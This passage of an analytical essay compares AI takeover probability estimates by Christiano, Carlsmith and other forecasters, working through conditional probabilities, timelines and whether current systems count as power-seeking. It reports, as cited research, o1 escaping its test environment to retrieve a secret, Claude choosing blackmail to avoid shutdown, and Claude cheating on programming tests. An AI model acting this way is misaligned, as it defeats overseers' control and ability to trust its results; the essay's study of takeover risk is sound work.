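Unlike Carlsmith, Christiano makes a single judgment about each route to takeover. He gives no separate probability that alignment is hard or that people deploy misaligned systems, so a critic who finds the 15% too high can't tell which step to dispute. In replies to readers, he says it is unclear how hard the problem is. The questions behind his uncertainty include whether AI systems will behave well in training while pursuing other aims, whether models that learn to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI will do before it can take over.

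Powerful AI is much more capable than APS systems, so an estimate limited to powerful AI would leave out more of the danger than one limited to APS systems. Christiano avoids this by counting any takeover that happens before human cognitive labour is obsolete, even if weaker systems cause it. The arrival of powerful AI mainly sets the start of the ten-year period over which he estimates the probability of mass death and a ruined future.

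His tree also has no calendar dates. One reader tried to compare it with estimates from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who reportedly gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Those figures imply that extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's probability of doom. Christiano's 20% and 46% imply a share of at most about 43%, even if every mass death is an extinction. But the reader pointed out that Christiano's ten-year window might end after 2050. If people build powerful AI in 2045 and it kills everyone in 2054, the extinction counts toward Christiano's 20% but not toward an estimate for 2050.

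The missing date also matters because Christiano's forecasts of AI progress have changed. In 2021 he told Filan there was perhaps a 25% chance that within twenty years AI would make most human activities much faster and take over most jobs. In 2023 he told Patel there was a 40% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, which would capture about a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth. The second milestone is far more demanding, yet he thought it more likely by about the same date.

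### Whether the figures assume that powerful AI arrives

Christiano states the 22% without any condition, but gives the 46% for the ten years after people build powerful AI. Since he adds the whole 22% to reach the 46%, he must either be assuming for both figures that powerful AI arrives or consider its arrival close to certain. In one reply he calls the 15% unconditional, but he is contrasting it with a figure that assumes nobody tries to prevent takeover, so he may not mean that the 15% also covers the case where powerful AI never arrives.

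Without a deadline, it makes little difference whether the 22% already assumes that powerful AI is built. Suppose takeover requires powerful AI, and he is 90% confident that people will eventually build it. If the 22% includes the possibility that they never do, the chance of takeover given powerful AI is 24%. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty he acknowledges in his numbers. The distinction would matter a great deal if someone added a date by which powerful AI might well not exist.

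### What "further down the line" means

Christiano's 7% is for a takeover "some day further down the line", which could mean centuries later. When a reader asked whether he meant within ten years of powerful AI, he answered that almost all of his takeover probability falls in that period. He hadn't separated earlier takeovers from later ones because his views weren't precise enough. The 7% therefore mostly covers systems that follow soon after the first powerful AI, while technology is changing very quickly.

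The ten-year limit can also make takeover look less deadly. Another reader noticed that Christiano's 11% for deaths from takeover includes only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. Dividing it by his 22% for takeover therefore gives a minimum of one half for the chance that a takeover would kill most humans. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover killing most humans later, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%.

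Christiano told Patel that he had guessed a 50-50 chance that humans would be killed after a takeover. He thinks AI systems could push people aside without killing them and would have only weak incentives to kill them. They might still do so because they were fighting a war against humans, or as a side effect of destroying the ecosystems that humans need. In a reply under his post, he says human survival would depend mainly on whether the systems cared at least a little about humans.

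### If nobody tried to prevent takeover

The 22% assumes realistic efforts to prevent takeover. In a discussion under the post, Christiano guessed that the chance of takeover would be 50% with no policy effort at all. He then corrected himself and said that the 50% was for human-built AI alone, so the comparable figure is the 15%. He put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90% if the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong.

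Without any prevention efforts, humanity gets past human-built AI without a takeover in half of all futures. For the total to reach 80–90%, a later takeover has to happen in 60–80% of that half. With realistic efforts, the equivalent figure is the 8% calculated above. Part of the difference comes from the time allowed, because the 80–90% covers the indefinite future. If the rest reflects a real drop in risk, the figures imply that Christiano expects prevention efforts to matter even more for successors than for human-built AI, perhaps because aligned AI would do much of the prevention work.

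Christiano doubts that "no effort" is a fully coherent condition. A company that stops its AI from deceiving customers is improving its product, but it may also be making takeover less likely. In his hypothetical case, companies still do this kind of work, and he thinks it might be enough by itself to prevent takeover. They also sell AI to police forces and armies, which use it to enforce the law and win wars. The case excludes new laws against AI. Someone who also imagined companies ignoring the problem should give a probability above 50%.

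The reader he was answering had given 95% or more, but under the different assumption that whatever people tried would be insufficient, which already rules out most of the ways that things could go well. Christiano still thought they had a real disagreement, because the arguments that takeover is a strong default hadn't persuaded him. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would give 44%.

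Doubling would be right if there were an even chance that the problem is real and hard, and almost no risk otherwise. This reading is close to what Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019, when he said the odds might be two to one in favour of a non-trivial problem existing.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Christiano asks readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He says he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. If his estimates here varied by the same proportions, the 15% could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%, and the 7% from about 5% to 9%. Human-built AI would then account for between just over half and about four-fifths of the takeover risk, so his view that it accounts for most of the risk would still hold.

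His podcast statements are consistent with the tree, allowing for this imprecision. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* quotes him as giving a 10–20% chance of takeover and up to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after human-level AI, which roughly match the 22% and the 46%. But Bankless, the podcast on which he said this, summarised the 10–20% as the chance that misaligned AI leads to catastrophe for humanity. A listener could easily mistake that for his estimate of every AI-related disaster.

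Some of Christiano's older figures measure the expected loss of future value, not the probability of takeover. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, and in 2021 he told Filan 10% or 20%. An expected loss equals the probability of takeover only if takeover destroys all the value of the future. In 2021 he thought a complete failure of alignment would come close to that, but in 2019 he had said that even unaligned AI was "probably not that bad". In 2019 he also used a narrow idea of alignment that left out successors. The 15% is therefore the closest match for the 2019 figure of 10%, and the rise is weak evidence that he became more worried.

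### Other ways of dividing the problem

*Success without dignity*, an online essay, divides the problem at nearly the same point as Christiano, between stopping misaligned AI of roughly human level and keeping AI aligned as it goes beyond that level. It argues that once people have aligned human-level AI, the world will probably change so much that almost any outcome is possible. The essay draws heavily on conversations with Christiano, so the similarity isn't independent support for his boundary.

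A reader who posted their own estimate under Christiano's divided the future by which of two things happens first, people solving alignment or AI taking over the world. They gave alignment a 60% chance of coming first and takeover 40%. They also set aside 10% for catastrophic misuse and a third of the total for futures that fit none of their categories. Takeover then comes to:

0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%

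This is almost the same as Christiano's 22%, but the reader thought the agreement mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. The reader also thought it less likely than Christiano did that humanity would ruin its future without a takeover. Christiano replied that his numbers added little to his basic position. He considers takeover a realistic possibility and expects a lot to happen in the ten years after powerful AI. He thinks the world is fairly robust against extinction but much less so against takeover, because nothing outside the system would correct it.

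## What the estimates say once the systems arrive

Much of Carlsmith's optimism in 2021 came from the chance that people would be unable to build APS systems by 2070 or would have little reason to. He put that chance at 48%. Once people can build the systems and are competing to do so, those doubts no longer apply, and only his later premises lower the estimate. Christiano's 22% would change much less, because he assumes that powerful AI arrives or treats its arrival as nearly certain.

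### Whether current systems meet the definition

In 2021, Carlsmith described existing AI systems as "some combination of non-agentic-planning and strategically unaware". He thought this might be a sign that the systems most important to the economy would continue to lack agentic planning and strategic awareness. His 2021 description fits the leading systems of 2026 less well.

To have advanced capability, a system needs to beat the best humans at only one set of tasks that bring power, and Carlsmith lists hacking as one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a strong candidate. According to *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because its hacking ability could do a lot of damage in the wrong hands. Anthropic instead gave it to banks and to security and infrastructure companies so that they could patch their software. A company that holds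 back a model gives up sales, so the decision is fair evidence that Mythos hacks well. It doesn't prove that Mythos beats the best human hackers, or that it can do their job almost without help, which Carlsmith's definition also requires.

In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes the broader claim that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". He is well placed to know, but he also sells the models, and he doesn't say here which capabilities he means.

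Agentic planning was already a low bar in 2021, when MuZero met it. Carlsmith found language models harder to judge because their text alone couldn't show whether they chose it by predicting its effects. A model's behaviour during a long task is better evidence. *On AI Doom* retells an example from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which OpenAI tested its model o1 by asking it to break into a server and retrieve a secret. The server had failed to start, so the task should have been impossible. But o1 found a way into the program running the whole test, and started the server with a command that made the server send back the secret. Anyone who knew that o1 was trying to get the secret could have predicted that it would look for another way in, and Carlsmith's criterion for agentic planning requires little more than that.

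Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training on thousands of tasks produces systems that doggedly pursue whatever goal they have. *On AI Doom* is less sure that training gives models strong preferences of their own. Carlsmith's planners needn't have lasting preferences, so this dispute affects how hard alignment is, not whether o1 belongs in the class.

Strategic awareness is more open to dispute. It requires a system to understand what power would do for it and to use that understanding in its plans. *On AI Doom* mentions an Anthropic experiment in which Claude may blackmail an employee about an affair to avoid being shut down. A model that chooses blackmail seems to represent shutdown as an obstacle and a secret as a source of power over a person. This is close to one of Carlsmith's sample questions, about what would happen if the system tried to stop humans from turning it off.

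A sceptic could reply that the model is continuing a familiar plot from the many thrillers in its training data. Carlsmith would accept an imitation of strategic awareness if it were close enough to make no difference to predictions. The test is therefore whether the model would behave the same way in unfamiliar situations that nobody designed to tempt it, and one staged scenario can't settle that.

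*Not all capabilities will be created equal* describes a much more demanding kind of strategic skill, which includes building coalitions, acquiring resources over several years and adapting plans as circumstances change. A system could be bad at all of this and still be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense.

The best current systems probably meet Carlsmith's deliberately broad definition, and the case is weakest for strategic awareness. But they would be among the least capable systems the definition covers.

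### Why AGI can still be years away

A forecaster can accept that APS systems exist and still doubt that AGI is close, because an APS system only needs to be exceptional at something. *On AI Doom* defines AGI as AI that can match an ordinary professional at almost every kind of mental work people pay for. The blogger gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, made up of a 15% chance that current methods are enough and a 25% chance that it arrives through one or two breakthroughs in design.

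The blogger's doubts are mostly about learning. Developers have already used much of the available text, and more of the improvement in newer models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This method seems to need far more computing power for each gain, and skills learned in one subject may not transfer to a distant one. Humans, by contrast, can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples. The essay also gives the opposing case, that researchers have repeatedly made AI do things sceptics said it never would.

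UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives similar reasons why automating most cognitive work is a hard standard to meet. AI systems would have to perform well even where nobody can easily check the answer. A strategic decision, for example, may take years to show its effects, and it can be hard to tell which action caused them. Systems would also have to stay on track through tasks that take people hours or days. UK AISI judged that AI performance was lagging in subjects where answers are harder to check. That judgment could soon be out of date, and because it is about automating work in general, it doesn't rule out an AI system that is superb at hacking.

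Carlsmith's first premise may already be true, even though the powerful AI Christiano describes, which would make human labour obsolete, has not arrived. Christiano expects almost all of the takeover risk to fall within a ten-year period that would not yet have begun.

### Crossing out the first two premises

The incentives premise also looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that somebody else may develop it anyway. That incentive can motivate even people who fear the technology. The premise could still fail in Carlsmith's unusual sense if systems without strategic awareness could do the same work as well and as cheaply.

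Suppose, though, that both premises are certain. The simplest way to update Carlsmith's estimate is to multiply the other four:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

His 5% becomes about 10%. The same calculation produces the following results for everyone who gave enough numbers, again with Wallace's missing last answer set to 100%.

| Forecaster | Product of all premises | Product with the first two certain |
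|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 23% |
| Wallace | 2% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 10% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters (final medians) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace's estimate rises more than twelvefold because he gave the feasibility premise a probability of only 10%. Nanda's estimate triples, mostly because he gave the incentives premise 50%. Kokotajlo's can't rise much because he expected both premises to hold. His estimate and Garfinkel's still differ by a factor of 37, down from about 110.

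The superforecasters' 0.3% comes from multiplying medians, which is a poor guide to the panel's opinion. Dividing their 1% headline estimate by their answers to the first two premises gives 1.4% instead.

### More years in which to fail

None of the figures in the last column is what these forecasters ought to believe if APS systems arrived in 2026. They had estimated what would happen if the systems became feasible at some point before 2070. That is an average over many possible arrival dates:

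P(D | F) = the sum over all years t of P(t | F) × P(D | t)

D is a catastrophe by 2070, F is APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, and t is the year they become feasible. Learning that t is 2026 removes all other years from the average, so the forecaster needs P(D | t = 2026), which nobody was asked to estimate.

An early arrival usually makes this probability higher than the average, because more time remains before the deadline. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% each year once APS systems exist. If they arrive in 2065, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. If they arrive in 2026, it is 1 − 0.995⁴⁴, or about 20%, even though the yearly risk is the same.

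A forecaster who believed this in 2021, and thought the systems were equally likely to arrive at any time between 2026 and 2070, would have reported a 10% chance of catastrophe given feasibility. If the forecaster then learned that the systems had arrived in 2026, the estimate should rise to 20%. Removing the first premise from the calculation would leave it at 10%.

The correction could also be close to zero. Suppose instead that the risk is 4% a year for five years, after which people have either brought the systems under control or found a stable way to live with them. The chance of catastrophe is then about 18% whether the systems arrive in 2026 or 2060. Christiano's expectation that almost all takeovers would come within ten years of powerful AI is closer to this pattern. The answers from people who used Carlsmith's chain don't show how they thought the risk would be spread over time.

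The correction also depends on when each person expected the systems. Kokotajlo's review gave a median date of 2030, so his answers were mostly about early arrivals and need little adjustment. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that people would be able to build the systems by 2070. Most of that 10% presumably fell in the later decades, which makes his 95% for high-impact failures and 75% for disempowerment more striking, since the failures would have had to happen quickly.

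The years already survived without a catastrophe are also evidence about the risk, though usually weak evidence. One such year is almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 0.5%, because at that risk a year without catastrophe is 99.5% likely. It would be strong evidence against a forecast that the first APS systems would take over within months.

### What an early arrival says about the danger

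The date is also evidence of what kind of systems people have built. Carlsmith noted in his report that timelines affect how much evidence present-day systems provide about future risks. If the first APS systems are language models with further training, researchers can study them directly instead of guessing at an unknown design from the 2050s.

Suppose a forecaster gave the alignment difficulty premise 40% by averaging over two possible designs. The forecaster saw a two-thirds chance that APS systems would be built on language models, which would make the premise 30% likely, and a one-third chance that they would learn everything in simulated worlds, which would make it 60% likely. If the first APS systems are built on language models, the forecaster should lower the 40% to 30%. With Carlsmith's other answers, the recalculated 10% would then fall to 7.4%. A forecaster who considered language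 models the more dangerous design, and so raised the 40% to 60%, would get about 15%.

Some of the evidence about language models is reassuring and some is not. *On AI Doom* argues that these models understand what people mean by helpfulness and that developers train them throughout to serve the user, so a superintelligent descendant might still want mainly to do as it was told. The essay also reports an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside Claude that they associate with desperation. The pattern grew stronger when Claude struggled with a programming task, and Claude became more likely to cheat on tests. When the researchers weakened the pattern, Claude stopped cheating.

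Yudkowsky and Soares regard such tools as admirable but insufficient, because people could notice that a system is plotting without knowing how to make one that doesn't. They add that nobody can choose what a trained system ends up wanting. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to calories, but they now seek out sweeteners that contain none. The blogger replies that most of evolution's truly bizarre results, such as the peacock's tail, come from sexual selection, which has no counterpart in AI training. This weakens the comparison with evolution, though a system's goals could be dangerous without being bizarre.

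Early arrival also leaves less time to prepare. One reason Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40% was that developers had decades to improve their methods. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he now stresses that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. He illustrates the danger of haste with an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your own country rushes and builds it first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. He chose these numbers to make a point about incentives, not as forecasts, but they show how much a conditional estimate can vary for the same class of system.

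His report also assumed that people would build APS systems alongside a wide variety of other AI, some of which might help manage the risk. If the most useful general-purpose models are themselves APS systems, there may be fewer other capable systems to help, and people would then have to rely on the systems they were trying to control. This would especially weaken the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism, because he expected dangerous APS systems to come well after other very capable AI.

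Wallace's 30% for alignment difficulty would also be less well supported if developers had built APS systems without understanding the systems' goals. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Wallace's updated total from 21% to about 29%.

A wide class requires a further correction. In the earlier forecast with a weak and a strong class, the chance of catastrophe given the weak class was 10%, partly because the strong systems had only a 50% chance of becoming feasible by the deadline. If the weak class arrives 44 years before the deadline, developers have much longer to reach the strong one. If that raised the chance of strong systems from 50% to 90%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 10% to 18%, even though the forecaster considers both kinds of system as dangerous as before.

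Most of these corrections raise the estimates, but evidence that language models are easy to align, or that governments respond well to early failures, would lower them. To update the estimates properly, someone would need to reassess the last four premises with the systems that exist, and when they arrived, in mind.

### Carlsmith and Christiano on one footing

Carlsmith's first premise could come true decades before or after Christiano's powerful AI arrives, so their estimates can't be compared until they refer to the same thing. The easiest question to use for both is how likely it is that some misaligned AI system takes over by 2070.

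Carlsmith's 2022 estimate of more than 10% is for existential catastrophe. He had given disempowerment a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe. If that figure hasn't changed, his estimate for disempowerment is above 10.5%.

Almost all of Christiano's 22% falls within ten years of powerful AI, so his estimate for 2070 is roughly 22% multiplied by the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2060. He hasn't given that chance, but in 2023 he gave a 40% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere by 2040. AI that could do so would surely have made human labour obsolete, so his probability for powerful AI by 2060 should be at least 40%. If takeover is equally likely whenever powerful AI arrives, his estimate for 2070 is between about 9% (0.40 × 0.22) and 22%.

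| Choice to be matched | Number or assumption needed | Does either man supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Chance that a takeover ruins the future | Yes: Carlsmith gives 95%, and Christiano counts every takeover |
| Date | Chance of powerful AI by about 2060 | No, though Christiano's 40% for 2040 sets a minimum |
| Date | Whether early arrivals are more dangerous than late ones | No |
| Class | Chance of powerful AI by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then | No |
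| Meaning of takeover | Whether Carlsmith's disempowerment and Christiano's takeover cover the same futures | No |

The class of AI system matters less for this question than it might seem to, because Christiano counts takeovers by weaker systems before human labour is obsolete, and Carlsmith's revised figure covers power-seeking AI in general. It matters a great deal for judging how dangerous Carlsmith considers powerful AI in particular. He gave a probability for APS systems by 2070, not for the automation of all human work.

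If Carlsmith's revised estimate is close to its minimum, the two estimates would be equal if Christiano gave powerful AI a 48% chance of arriving by 2060. If he considered its arrival by then certain, his estimate would be about twice Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's original 5% and Christiano's 46% for a ruined future differ ninefold, but most of that gap comes from Carlsmith's later revision and from the disasters other than takeover that Christiano includes.

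### Estimates since 2022

In November 2025, as he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that companies like Anthropic are building technology with a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so his estimate may not have changed since 2022. He gives no deadline and doesn't divide the estimate into premises. It may include disasters other than power-seeking, since he also worries about AI misuse.

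He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and doing so made him more pessimistic. He summarises the plan as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. People would have little experience with those systems and might not be able to trust them, and the work would happen under commercial and political pressure. He has some sympathy with the view that it is easy to write a rule against taking over the world but hard to build systems that obey any rules. These are reasons to raise his old argument's estimate for alignment difficulty, and possibly its estimate for disempowerment.

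He now writes mostly about superintelligence, a much narrower class than APS systems, so a new estimate for superintelligence would not directly update his 2021 estimate, even if he used the same premises.

Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has turned to proposing remedies. In his team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development (discussed in a July 2026 interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The plan is a proposal, not a prediction, so its success in the scenario doesn't show how likely he thinks success is. At the other end of the range, Thorstad (2026) still argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking is unproven.

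*On AI Doom* offers a new decomposition that names its system classes. The blogger thinks a misaligned system would probably have to be superintelligent to have a decent chance of taking over, and defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds the top human expert at every cognitive task. The estimate gives AGI a 40% chance within ten years and superintelligence a 60% chance within about fifteen years of that:

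0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

The blogger calls this number "deeply unscientific". It covers a period of up to about 25 years, ending around 2051, and excludes any AGI that takes more than ten years to arrive.

Multiplying the 24% by the probability that superintelligence would cause a takeover gives a takeover estimate. The essay puts Yudkowsky and Soares's probability of extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence, above 95%. Together, the two figures imply a probability of extinction of about 23%. The blogger rejects several of the pair's arguments and so has reason to go lower. But even a probability of 42%, less than half of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure, would give an overall risk of 10% by about 2051, two decades before Carlsmith's deadline.
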